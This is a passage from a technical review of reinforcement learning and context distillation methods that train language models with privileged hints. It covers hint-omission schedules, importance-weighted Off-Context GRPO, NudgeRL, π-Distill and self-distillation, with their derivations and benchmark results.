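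The advantage of annealing is harder to interpret. Over the whole run, the annealed schedule omitted an average of 70% of the rules, compared with 20% for the fixed schedule, and it also added unneeded rules. The main comparison has no run with a fixed rate of 70%. Annealing may have worked better because the rate rose gradually, or because the model had more practice recalling rules.

A bad schedule also does less harm in supervised learning. If the program removes the rules too soon, the model still sees the right answer to every example. In reinforcement learning, a model that loses its hints too soon may go back to failing every rollout. With groups of eight rollouts, the success rate without hints must reach about 8% before half the groups contain a success, so a schedule that removes all hints earlier leaves most groups without a success for the model to learn from.

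For agents, SKILL0 (Lu et al.) withdraws skill files on a timetable of this kind, while SKILLC (Lin et al.) bases withdrawal on the measured gap between success with and without them. SKILLC did better in the household game, but it also calculates advantages differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the timing contributed.

### Letting the model's attempts decide

A developer can avoid a timetable by giving a hint only when the model has just failed without one. Liao and colleagues do this in SAGE, where the hints are outlines of a reference solution in three strengths. Each time a problem comes up, the model writes a group of answers to the plain prompt. If at least one is correct, the program uses that group for the update. If all fail, the model tries again with the weakest outline, then stronger ones, until an answer is correct or the strongest outline has failed too.

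This rule sets a different omission rate for each problem and changes it as the model improves. With groups of eight, the chance that the plain attempts are enough depends on the plain success rate as follows:

| Plain success rate | Chance that the update uses no hint |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.10 | 57% |
| 0.20 | 83% |
| 0.30 | 94% |

The rate at which hints are left out therefore rises without a preset schedule. In Liao and colleagues' run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of problems that used a hint, out of 128 in each batch, fell during training. The program also avoids giving unneeded hints on problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

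The model pays for this with extra attempts. On a problem with a 1% success rate, nearly every visit takes at least two groups of rollouts. A cheaper version, SAGE-LIGHT, took only 1.2 times as long as ordinary GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.3 times for SAGE. It looks at the success rate on each problem in the previous pass through the data, and strengthens the hint by one level if that rate was below 35%. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were close:

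| Model | GRPO | SAGE-LIGHT | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.1 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.7 | 68.9 | 70.0 |

SAGE-LIGHT never weakens a hint after adding it, so the model doesn't attempt that problem from the plain prompt again. The runs lasted only about four passes through the data, which limits the harm, but in a longer run a developer would want a rule for weakening hints. The 35% cutoff is also generous, since most groups already contain both successes and failures when the model's success rate from the plain prompt is 30%.

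Agrawal and colleagues' adaptive variant of Off-Context GRPO also tries the plain prompt first, and it can need even more attempts. It samples one group of 16 rollouts with the plain prompt and up to five more groups of 16 with guidance, so a difficult problem can take 96 rollouts in a single training step. The variant scored no higher than the fixed version.

Discarding the failed groups does not bias these methods much, because a group with no successes would have contributed nothing to the update anyway. A more serious limitation is that a rule based on failure gives the most help on the hardest problems, where, by the calculation, the context should be left out most often. In the shortcut example with β = 0.02, at least 85% of plain groups of eight fail, even if the model always uses the robust method. Most updates on that problem then come from guided prompts, and training still favors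 the shortcut. The rule therefore works best with hints that are difficult to copy from.

### Choosing a rate on validation tasks

The best rate depends heavily on the context and the method, so a developer should treat 0.5 as a starting point and test others. They should compare plain success rates on held-out validation tasks, and keep a separate set of test tasks unused until they have chosen a rate.

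Measurements on the starting model can narrow the range of omission rates to try. If the model already succeeds without help on more than about 10% of attempts at the training tasks, most groups of eight will contain an unaided success, and a high omission rate does little harm. If it succeeds on only about 1%, a high omission rate leaves most groups without a success, so it makes sense to include lower rates. It also helps to read some guided answers. If they mostly copy the hint, weakening the hint is likely to help more than adjusting the omission rate.

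Reasonable rates to try are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 1 is the control run without the context. If the context has several parts, each rate should be the probability of removing all of them together. Every run should use the same starting model, tasks and compute.

The training reward is useless for this choice, since it rises whenever more prompts contain hints. Suppose the runs end with these invented results:

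| Omission rate | Guided success | Plain success in validation | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1 | not measured | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For simplicity, the last column assumes that success rates are the same on training and validation tasks. A setting of 0.25 ranks first in that column, although that run ended below the control on plain prompts. Validation scores are highest at 0.5 and 0.75, but the difference of 0.01 is too small to choose between them. At a success rate of about 30%, a difference of three percentage points reaches two standard errors with roughly 1,900 tasks, each attempted once. Using the same tasks for every run reduces the noise somewhat.

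Repeating the two leading runs with new random seeds is the best way to tell which rate is better. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If four rates were equally good and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of the four scores would be about one point too high on average. The developer should therefore retrain at the chosen rate with a new seed and score that model on the unused test tasks.

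If the best rate is 1, the hints are not helping, and the developer can change them or train without them. If the best rate is the lowest one tested, the next run should try a lower one. If success without the hint stays flat at every rate while success with it climbs, the model is learning something that works only with the hint, and a different rate is unlikely to fix that.

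## Correcting the update for answers written with the context

If a model keeps learning things that work only with the hint, the developer can change how guided rollouts update the model. Agrawal and colleagues' Off-Context GRPO uses these rollouts to update the model's behaviour under the plain prompt directly, instead of relying on shared parameters to carry over what the model learns with the hint. The update then needs a correction, because the model would seldom have produced the guided answers from the plain prompt.

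### Two prompts in one update

Let P(y) be the probability that the model writes the answer y from the plain prompt, and r(y) the answer's reward. The change to the parameters that raises the plain success rate fastest is:

∇s0 = average over plain rollouts of r(y) ∇log P(y)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase, so ∇log P(y) is the change that makes y more probable from the plain prompt. The plain prompt has two roles in this formula. It produces the answers, and it is the prompt under which successful answers become more probable. With a hint, a different prompt can fill each role:

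| Method | Prompt that produces the answer | Prompt under which its probability changes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Plain | Plain | None needed |
| Guided GRPO | Guided | Guided | None |
| Uncorrected transfer | Guided | Plain | None |
| Off-Context GRPO | Guided | Plain | Importance weight |

Guided GRPO samples answers and updates the model with the same prompt, but that prompt includes the context, so the update targets the success rate with the context rather than without it. Uncorrected transfer updates the model's behavior on the plain prompt, as intended, but treats answers written with the context as though the plain prompt had produced them.

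PrefixRL masks the hint by leaving its tokens out of the update, but this does not solve the problem. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the tokens being updated still follow the hint. Suppose the hint contains the first three lines of a solution and the model writes the fourth. The update makes the fourth line more probable after the other three, but a model with the plain prompt doesn't have those three lines. The method maximizes the guided success rate with or without the mask.

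### Deriving the importance weight

Let Q(y) be the probability of the answer y from the guided prompt. The importance weight is P(y) / Q(y). In this invented example, the model can give three answers to a problem, two of them correct:

| Answer | Reward | Plain probability, P | Guided probability, Q | Weight, P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the hint | 1 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0025 |
| Derives the result | 1 | 0.019 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
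| Makes a mistake | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.96 |

The plain success rate s0 is 0.02 and the guided success rate s1 is 0.5, so an unweighted average of the rewards from guided rollouts gives 0.5. If the program first multiplies each reward by its weight, the average is 0.4 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.02, which equals s0, so the program can use answers written with the hint to estimate how well the model does without it.

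The same cancellation works for any quantity f(y):

average over guided rollouts of (P/Q) f = Σ Q (P/Q) f = Σ P f = average over plain rollouts of f

To get the update, set f(y) to r(y) ∇log P(y). Since P ∇log P equals ∇P, the sum becomes:

Σ P r ∇log P = Σ r ∇P = ∇ Σ P r = ∇s0

The weighted guided update is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many rollouts approaches the true gradient of the plain success rate. The proof requires that the guided prompt can produce every successful answer that the plain prompt can. If Q is zero for one of these answers, it never appears in a guided rollout, and no weight can correct for that. The proof also treats each response as a whole and gives it a single weight.

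### How much credit successes and failures get

The average weight of a successful guided answer depends only on the two success rates. Guided successes have a total probability of s1. Multiplying each one's probability by its weight turns Q into P, so the weighted total is s0. The same reasoning applies to failures:

average weight of a success = s0 / s1

average weight of a failure = (1 − s0) / (1 − s1)

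With s0 = 0.02 and s1 = 0.5, the correction multiplies successes by 0.04 on average and failures by 1.96. If the baseline is the guided success rate, the advantage is +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure before the correction, and averages +0.02 and −0.98 after it.

Agrawal and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to assign credit, because the model gets little credit for a success that it owes to the hint. In the table, an answer that copies the hint keeps 0.25% of its credit, and one that derives the result keeps 19%. They also describe a rollout that uses only a light hint and has a weight close to 1, so it keeps nearly full credit. A single answer can have a weight that high, but successes can't typically have one when the hint helps a lot. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.02 to 0.5, successes have an average weight of 0.04, however little of the solution the hint reveals.

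### If the average update is the same, where does the gain come from?

A serious problem with the formula is that the credit for guided successes nearly vanishes when s0 is close to zero, which is where hints matter most. Unbiasedness leads to the same problem, because if the corrected update has the same average as an update from plain rollouts, the two kinds of training are the same with enough rollouts.

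Agrawal and colleagues reply that failures still carry information. On a very hard problem, plain GRPO sees almost no variation in reward, while the corrected update goes on lowering the probability of failed answers. They add the condition that the average direction of those failures must not be zero, and this condition turns out to matter. Let S be the average of ∇log P(y) over the plain prompt's successes, and F its average over the plain prompt's failures. Because all the probabilities must add up to 1, these directions cancel out:

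s0 S + (1 − s0) F = 0

With s0 = 0.02, F is −0.0204 times S. Substituting this into the average corrected update, 0.01 S − 0.49 F, gives 0.01 S + 0.01 S, or 0.02 S. This is exactly the gradient of the plain success rate, and failures supply half of it. Both halves shrink as s0 approaches zero.

Guidance can change only the noise in the update. In 50 plain rollouts, the model succeeds once on average and gets a credit of 1, while in 50 guided rollouts it succeeds 25 times with an average credit of 0.04 per success, which also adds up to 1. But 85% of plain groups of eight contain no success, compared with 0.4% of guided groups. Guidance therefore replaces rare large steps with frequent small ones, which can help a great deal in a short run.

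Whether the noise falls depends on the baseline. The next table uses the three-answer example and assumes that ∇log P(y) has length 1 for every answer. The last column shows the average squared size of one rollout's contribution to the update. All three rows have the same average contribution, so a larger value in that column means more noise.

| Rollouts | Baseline | Average squared contribution |
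|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Guided, with the weight | 0.5 | 0.481 |
| Guided, with the weight | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Off-Context GRPO takes its baseline from the guided group, as in the middle row. Each failure contributes −0.98, and these large contributions have to cancel one another out. In this example, the result is about 25 times as noisy as plain training. If the baseline is instead the plain success rate, failures contribute very little, and the noise is about a fifth of plain training's.

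Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, recommend the plain baseline for a related method. Their model answers a question, reads a critique of its answer and tries again, so the critique is the privileged context. They subtract the average reward of the first attempts from the reward of each second attempt, and prove that this keeps the weighted update unbiased. The plain baseline also helps when the context is very helpful. If the guided success rate is 0.9, all eight guided rollouts succeed in 43% of groups. In those groups, a baseline computed from the guided rollouts makes every advantage zero, although the model may still fail without the context. The plain baseline gives the successes a positive advantage until the model no longer needs the context, but it requires the program to sample plain rollouts on the same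 problem as well.

The argument still fails when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In groups of eight, the division multiplies the average plain update by about 2.6 in this example and the average corrected update by about 1.9. A single success among seven failures gets an advantage of +2.65, so the division already amplifies rare plain successes.

According to the response-level theory, therefore, Off-Context GRPO pushes the model no harder toward the right answer than plain training does, and it may well add noise when it uses the guided group's baseline. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless measured higher average benchmark scores with it than with ordinary GRPO. Differences between their program and the theory probably explain part of this gain.

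### Token-level weights and clipping

The program weights each token's part of the update separately. A token's weight is its probability given the plain prompt and the answer so far, divided by its probability given the guided prompt and the same text. The product of these weights would be the weight for the whole answer, but the program doesn't compute it.

This changes how much credit an answer gets. If a 500-token answer has a weight of 0.04 and the hint affected every token equally, each token's weight is 0.994, so a success keeps over 99% of its credit instead of 4%. If the answer copies the hint and has a weight of 0.0025, the difference may be concentrated in the ten tokens that state the key step. In that case, those ten tokens each get a weight of 0.55 and the other 490 keep full credit.

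With token-level weights, the signal from successes doesn't vanish on hard problems. The update makes guided successes more probable from the plain prompt at close to full strength, and is weaker mainly on the tokens that depended on the hint. This is reasonable, but the proof no longer covers it. Each token's weight corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the hint's influence on all the text before it. The update is therefore biased, and the factors of 0.04 and 1.96 don't describe it.

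Clipping adds a further bias. GRPO normally uses it to limit how far the model moves from the version that wrote the rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same rule, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, to the ratio between the two prompts:

| Token's weight | In a success | In a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Counts, with reduced credit | Ignored |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Counts | Counts |
| Above 1.2 | Ignored | Counts, with no upper limit |

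In a successful answer, the program ignores tokens that are far more likely under the plain prompt than under the guided one. In a failed answer, it ignores tokens that are much more likely under the guided prompt, but it does not limit the largest weights. These limits apply from the first update. In ordinary GRPO they would have no effect, because the training setup makes only one update per batch of rollouts and the ratio would be 1.

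The sampling settings also depart from the proof's assumptions. At each step, the program excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 5% of the probability, so some answers that are possible under the plain prompt can't be sampled under the guided prompt. The proof also uses raw rewards, while the program divides them by the group's standard deviation.

### Why longer hints make the weight less reliable

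Importance weights cause trouble when they vary widely, because a few rollouts with very large weights can then dominate an update. Agrawal and colleagues limit this variation with an assumption about the hint. Adding any one hint token may change the log-probability of the model's next token by at most some amount η, up or down. A hint with n tokens can then change it by at most nη, since the program could add the hint's tokens one at a time and each would contribute at most η. This gives limits for the weight of a single token in the answer:

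e^(−nη) ≤ weight ≤ e^(nη)

variance of the weight ≤ e^(2nη) − 1

The variance formula follows because the weight averages 1 over guided tokens and its square is at most e^(2nη). If η were 0.01, a 50-token hint would allow weights between 0.61 and 1.65, with a variance of up to 1.7. A 200-token hint would allow weights between 0.14 and 7.4, with a variance of up to 54. This growth in variance is the theoretical reason for choosing the shortest prefix that produces a success.

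Agrawal and colleagues stress that the bound grows with the length of the hint and not with the length of the answer, which is true only for the weight of a single token. The weight of a whole answer with T tokens can range from e^(−Tnη) to e^(Tnη), so its bound grows with both lengths. The proof of unbiasedness needs the whole answer's weight, so it does not cover the single-token weights, for which the theory offers low variance.

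The assumption is also doubtful for hints that reveal a result, because a hint's content can matter more than its length. If the hint ends with the number 25, that one token might raise the probability of writing 25 from 0.01 to 0.99, a change of 4.6 in the log-probability. The formula still holds with η = 4.6, but its limit is then far too loose to be useful.

Song and colleagues found that on problems from AIME 2024, an answer's log-probability differed between their two prompts by 142 on average, a factor of more than 10^61 in probability. No program could use weights that extreme for whole answers. For single tokens, the average difference was only 0.13, or about 14% in probability, but the standard deviation was 0.55. Their context includes a complete failed attempt as well as the critique, so a short hint would probably produce smaller differences.

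### Raising the plain probability directly

A simpler method leaves the weight out. NudgeRL, the keyword method of Lee and colleagues, uses this approach for its extra loss, which they call policy correction:

policy-correction loss = −average over rollouts of A(y) log P(y)

Here A(y) is the rollout's advantage. NudgeRL takes an answer that the model wrote with a keyword in the prompt, removes the keyword, and recalculates the answer's probability. Minimizing the loss raises that probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. NudgeRL multiplies this loss by 0.1 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO loss, which still changes each answer's probability under its original prompt.

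Without the weight, guided successes keep full credit, including those that copy the hint. In the three-answer example, the model copies the hint four times as often as it derives the result, so copying gets four times as much of the positive update. With response-level weights, deriving the result would get 19 times as much as copying. Learning to write the copied solution from the plain prompt raises the success rate on that training problem, but the model may just be memorizing the solution. In NudgeRL, the hint is a keyword, which reveals too little for this to matter much, but the risk would be greater if the hint were half a worked solution.

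Lee and colleagues tested three coefficients with everything else unchanged, including the omission rate of 0.5. The scores are single-attempt accuracy without keywords:

| Benchmark | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 0.1 | Coefficient 0.5 | Ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.423 | 0.482 | 0.425 | 0.444 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.362 | 0.393 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.730 | 0.749 |
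| MATH | 0.628 | 0.660 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.560 | 0.598 | 0.536 | 0.557 |

Without the extra loss, training with keywords and dropping them half the time beat ordinary GRPO by only 0.003. It did worse on three of the four benchmarks, and the whole lead came from the AMC. Most of NudgeRL's advantage appeared only when the update also directly changed the probabilities of answers given the plain prompt.

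The size of the benefit is uncertain because these are single runs, and the run with a coefficient of 0.1 may have scored high partly by chance. If chance added 0.02 to its score, the loss contributed about 0.018 rather than 0.038. With a coefficient of 0.5, the average was below that of ordinary GRPO. Lee and colleagues suggest that a large coefficient ties the model too closely to the answers it sampled.

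Lee and colleagues adapted the loss, along with its coefficient, from Song and colleagues, who had also derived the importance weight, in February 2026. The paper on Off-Context GRPO bears a date of September. Song and colleagues tried the weight and then dropped it in favor of the unweighted loss with the plain baseline. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a much larger model writing the critiques. One of their tasks is a logic puzzle in which the model has to work out which characters tell the truth:

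| Training | Correct at first attempt | Correct after a critique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.119 |
| GRPO on first attempts | 0.373 | not reported |
| GRPO on both attempts | 0.352 | 0.636 |
| GRPO on both attempts, plus the unweighted loss | 0.802 | 0.896 |

Training on both attempts taught the model to use critiques, but left its first attempts slightly worse than ordinary GRPO did. Adding the loss more than doubled the first-attempt success rate. But on a puzzle about distances in a grid, GRPO on both attempts raised first-attempt success to 0.950 without the loss, compared with 0.125 for GRPO on first attempts alone. The loss helped much less on a set of 500 MATH problems, where the model scored 0.548 with it and 0.526 with ordinary GRPO after training on the same collection of competition problems.

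### Conflicting results without the weight

Agrawal and colleagues also trained their method without the weight. They sampled rollouts from guided prompts, masked the hints, and updated the model as though the answers had come from plain prompts. The training curves show sudden jumps in the size of the update, a growing gap between the answers' log-probabilities under the two prompts, and finally a collapse in the reward. With the weight, training remained stable. The paper gives no benchmark scores for the collapsed run.

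Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on the truth-telling puzzle and on MATH problems was less stable with the weight than without it, under two different clipping rules. They applied the weights token by token, as Off-Context GRPO does, and one of their clipping rules is the kind it uses.

The disagreement may come partly from the different contexts. After a critique, the model writes a complete new answer, which could equally well follow the plain prompt. After a solution prefix, Agrawal and colleagues ask the model to complete the solution, so some answers may start halfway through. Making such an answer more probable from the plain prompt would teach the model to skip the opening steps. Most of the answer's tokens would look natural given the ones before them, but the first few would be very improbable without the prefix, and the weight reduces the credit for those few.

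The baseline may also matter. With a plain baseline near zero, failures have almost no effect. With the guided group's average as the baseline, the update lowers the probability of failed answers, and because a log-probability has no lower limit, it can keep doing so even for answers the model already almost never gives under the plain prompt. The baseline can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues also ran the unweighted loss with the guided group's baseline. It did worse than with the plain baseline, but still better than imitating the correct second attempts.

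Another difference is how much else the model learns from. Song and colleagues keep ordinary reinforcement learning on first attempts in the same update, and in NudgeRL the unweighted loss counts a tenth as much as the main loss. In the run that collapsed, the training set also included plain prompts for the same problems, but the starting model had failed those problems in all 64 attempts, so these prompts did little to stabilize the model.

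Neither paper tested the other's kind of context, so the choice of method depends on the hint. The unweighted loss, with a small coefficient such as 0.1, suits light hints that leave the model to write a complete answer. The token-level weight is safer for solution prefixes. Developers should log the size of the updates with either method, because in the run that collapsed, the updates grew early in training, before the reward fell.

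## Teaching the plain-prompt model from a copy that sees the context

A reinforcement learning update gives a whole answer one score, with or without an importance weight, while context distillation gives the model a target for every token. A student that sees only the plain prompt learns to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher that also sees the privileged context. The teacher can be the same model with a longer prompt, so the developer doesn't need a larger model. The student can still learn from the teacher's probabilities when every rollout fails.

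### Matching the teacher at every token

At each position in an answer, let P(v) be the student's probability for the next token v, and Q(v) the teacher's. A standard loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, averaged over the positions:

loss = average over positions of Σ Q(v) log(Q(v) / P(v))

Suppose there are three possible next tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The loss at this position is 1.03. Training changes the network's raw score for each token in proportion to Q − P, the teacher's probability minus the student's. It therefore raises the first token's score in proportion to 0.6 and lowers the other two scores in proportion to 0.4 and 0.2. The loss reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

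Swapping P and Q in the formula gives the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes a student less for settling on one of the teacher's methods. If the teacher uses two methods equally often and the student uses one of them 99% of the time, the loss is 1.61 in the original direction and 0.64 in reverse. Training with the reverse KL can therefore make the student's answers less varied.

The program also needs an answer on which to compare the teacher and the student, and either can write it. If the teacher writes it, the answer is more likely to be good, but the student trains on text it would seldom have written. In use, the student has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead it into situations that training never covered. Robert and Qader (2026) call this exposure bias in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of this line of research. If the student writes the answer, training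 covers the situations it actually gets into, but the teacher then assigns probabilities to an attempt it might have begun differently.

### Instructions that stay the same for every task

Early work on context distillation used general instructions rather than hints. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic introduced the method under this name in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wrote a long prompt of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They then trained the model so that its probabilities without the prompt would match those it gave with the prompt, which freed the space the conversations took up.

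Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, applied a similar idea to safety rules in *Deliberative Alignment*. A model first answers requests with the relevant written rules in its prompt and refers to them in its reasoning. A second model, which also sees the rules, filters out poor answers. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the answers. In a final reinforcement learning stage, a model with access to the rules supplies the reward. The trained model can then recall the rules and reason about them without seeing them in its prompt.

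More recent work extends this to agents. Alakuijala and colleagues distilled tool manuals and advice on good practice into a model that no longer needed them, while Lu and colleagues withdrew skill files during reinforcement learning. Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, stored the distilled knowledge in small modules that a developer can attach when needed. Penaloza and colleagues suggest that their methods could also teach general behaviours better than ordinary supervised training, but they tested these methods only on records of successful runs.

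These contexts suit distillation because they are the same for many tasks. A student that is repeatedly trained to match a teacher that sees the same rules can store those rules in its parameters. It can't do the same with the solution to a single problem, which it won't meet again in use.

### Choices that depend on missing information

A student can't reproduce a choice that depends on information it lacks, a limitation known as the imitation gap. Suppose each task can be solved by only one of two methods, and each method is right for half the tasks. A teacher that sees a hint identifying the right method succeeds on every task. The student can't tell the tasks apart, so it matches the teacher most closely by choosing each method half the time, and it succeeds on 50% of tasks.

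The student might do much better by behaving differently from the teacher. Suppose a short check would reveal the right method, and a student that always runs it succeeds 90% of the time. The teacher never runs the check because it already knows the result. Matching the teacher therefore trains the student not to check, and keeps its success rate at 50%. A reward for correct answers would favor checking, which is one reason to combine distillation with reinforcement learning.

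Mathematics is a less extreme case, because the problem determines the answer. But a student may still have to try several approaches and go back over its work, while a teacher with the solution has little reason to do either. Robert and Qader warn that a very informative context can also teach the student shortcuts it can't use without the context.

### When the teacher writes the answers

Penaloza and colleagues' main method, π-Distill, uses one model as both teacher and student and trains both roles at once. The teacher writes the answers. Training the teacher first and distilling it afterwards gave worse results in early experiments, and the developer would have to guess which saved copy to distil.

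Let P(y) and Q(y) again be the probabilities of a whole answer under the plain and guided prompts, r its reward, and D the KL divergence from Q to P. The method maximizes a weighted sum of two objectives:

teacher objective = average over guided rollouts of r − βD

student objective = average over guided rollouts of (P/Q) r − βD

total = α × teacher objective + (1 − α) × student objective

The student objective contains the importance weight P/Q, so its reward term is the average reward from the plain prompt, apart from errors caused by token-level weights and clipping. Both objectives include the penalty D, scaled by the constant β. The teacher objective holds P fixed, so the penalty keeps the teacher close to answers the student might plausibly write, while the student objective holds Q fixed, so the penalty pulls the student toward the teacher.

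At α = 1, the program trains only the teacher, and the student improves only because it shares the teacher's parameters. This is reinforcement learning on guided prompts with a penalty for departing from the model's behaviour on plain prompts. At α = 0, the program trains only the student, on the teacher's answers, and any improvement in the teacher comes through the shared parameters. At α = 0.5, it trains both equally.

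Penaloza and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks that require many tool calls. Travel Planner has 45 training tasks and 180 test tasks. The retail part of τ-Bench, which simulates customer service, has 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks. The privileged context came from successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, which solved all the travel training tasks and 300 of the retail ones. For each solved task, the researchers used the actions, but not the reasoning, from the successful run with the fewest steps.

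The table gives success rates without the context, averaged over three training runs. "Imitation, then RL" means supervised training on the larger model's runs, including its reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. On-policy self-distillation is a related method in which the student writes the answers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: travel (%) | Qwen3-4B: retail (%) | Qwen3-8B: travel (%) | Qwen3-8B: retail (%) |
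|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 5.0 | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary RL | 25.1 | 15.2 | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Imitation, then RL | 26.4 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| π-Distill, α = 0 | 28.5 | 25.3 | 40.7 | 31.1 |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 22.6 | 41.1 | 30.6 |
| π-Distill, α = 1 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 44.1 | 29.7 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 29.8 | 23.1 | 37.5 | 27.3 |

Every version of π-Distill beat ordinary reinforcement learning. The larger model's best travel score was 11.8 points higher than imitation followed by reinforcement learning, although π-Distill never used the reasoning. That score nearly equalled DeepSeek-V3.1's 45.0%. On retail tasks, π-Distill led imitation by only 2.0 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.1 between imitation runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 remained far ahead at 51.3%. The scores come from the best-performing kind of context and the best three consecutive checkpoints,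 which tends to favor methods with more variants to choose from.

The method can't help a model that fails even with the context. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored zero on both benchmarks and produced no successful runs from guided prompts, so Penaloza and colleagues first had to train it to imitate runs that included reasoning. π-Distill then raised its scores to at most 14.1% on travel and 18.6% on retail, compared with 12.4% and 16.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

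The best value of α depended on the context. Training only the student worked well when the context helped but changed the model's answers little, as with a list of tool names on the retail tasks. It failed when the context initially lowered the teacher's success rate, because the teacher then had little to pass on. Training the teacher fixed this, since the teacher could learn to use the context.

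In teacher-only training on the retail tasks, with only tool names as context, the teacher learned to ignore the context. The guided and plain answers soon became almost identical, and the model ended up worse than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training both was the most reliable choice, coming last in only one of 16 comparisons. A positive β gave the best performance in 17 of 21 configurations. These patterns are observational, because the kinds of context differed in several ways at once.

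The teacher's answers can also mention the context. Penaloza and colleagues noticed that tokens such as "hint" had a very high KL divergence, since a student that isn't given the hint is unlikely to mention one. Penalizing how often such words appeared made little difference to the model's final performance. Even without these words, an answer can still rely on the hint.

### When the student writes the answers

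In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an answer to the plain prompt, and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token of it. Zhao and colleagues proposed one version, OPSD, in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, in January 2026. Hübotter and colleagues proposed another, SDPO, within days, in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. As Robert and Qader describe it, an OPSD training step works as follows:

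1. The student writes one answer of at most 1,024 tokens.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model receives the problem, its reference solution, and an instruction to reason independently after reading the solution.
3. The program runs this copy over the student's answer and records its next-token probabilities at every position, without having it write anything.
4. The program computes the KL divergence from teacher to student at each position, limiting how much any one vocabulary item can contribute.
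5. It averages the results and updates only the student.

The loss doesn't depend on whether the student's answer is correct. If the student makes an error in the third line, the teacher's probabilities for the fourth line are still conditioned on that error. Because the teacher's prompt contains the solution, the teacher may favor a correction, or tokens that fit the solution but make no sense after the student's text.

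SDPO replaces the reference solution with feedback on the answer. For a programming task, it runs the student's code and gives the teacher the resulting error message. The teacher recalculates the probabilities of the same code with that message in its prompt. The teacher also changes slowly as the student learns, rather than staying frozen. Since the feedback comes from running the code, a developer can also use SDPO on a single hard problem after deployment, by repeatedly running code and training on the errors.

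Robert and Qader report that OPSD matches or exceeds GRPO on mathematics while generating far fewer tokens, because GRPO samples eight answers per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long. They add that generating fewer tokens doesn't reduce the compute per step. In timings they cite, at an equal budget, a step on an 8-billion-parameter model took 20.6 seconds with OPSD and 11.2 with GRPO, but OPSD needs fewer steps.

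The published scores also depend on when training stops. With OPSD, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 at its best checkpoint but 41.1% at the end of the run. Robert and Qader add that on a benchmark as small as AIME, the same model's scores can differ by up to 15 points between runs with different random seeds for sampling.

Penaloza and colleagues tested a version of OPSD with a reward and the reverse KL divergence. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning for both Qwen models, as the table above shows. It usually did best with the most detailed context, the full list of tool calls with their arguments. But for the larger Qwen model on retail tasks, that context gave the worst result of the three contexts. It had moved the teacher's probabilities so far from the student's that the penalty seems to have hindered learning.

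### Evidence of harm in models that think at length

The greatest concern is about models that write long reasoning before they answer. Robert and Qader cite losses of up to 17% for such models after self-distillation, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score. A fall from 50% to 41.5% would be a relative loss of 17% but only 8.5 percentage points.

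In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) found smaller losses and some gains. They trained four models in thinking mode on mathematics and on logic puzzles about which characters tell the truth. SDPO lowered the smallest model's average mathematics score from 51.9% to 48.9%, while GRPO raised it to 55.1%. On AIME 2024, one of the three mathematics benchmarks, SDPO's score fell by 6.1 points, or 12.6% in relative terms. OPSD raised the average mathematics score of all four models, but by less than GRPO did.

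Answers usually became shorter during self-distillation, and in some runs the reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues attribute this to "privilege-induced style drift". A teacher that has read a solution writes more directly and with less hesitation, and the student learns this style along with the mathematics. To measure the effect, they separated content tokens, such as numbers and operators, from style tokens, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and paragraph breaks. The solution changed the log-probability of a style token by 0.263 on average, but that of a content token by only 0.083.

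Shorter answers aren't bad in themselves, but a token such as "Wait" often marks the point where a model notices a mistake. A student that learns the teacher's confidence without having the teacher's solution may stop checking its work, as in the imitation gap example. Kaur and colleagues (2026) proposed that this loss of reconsideration is why self-distillation harms thinking models.

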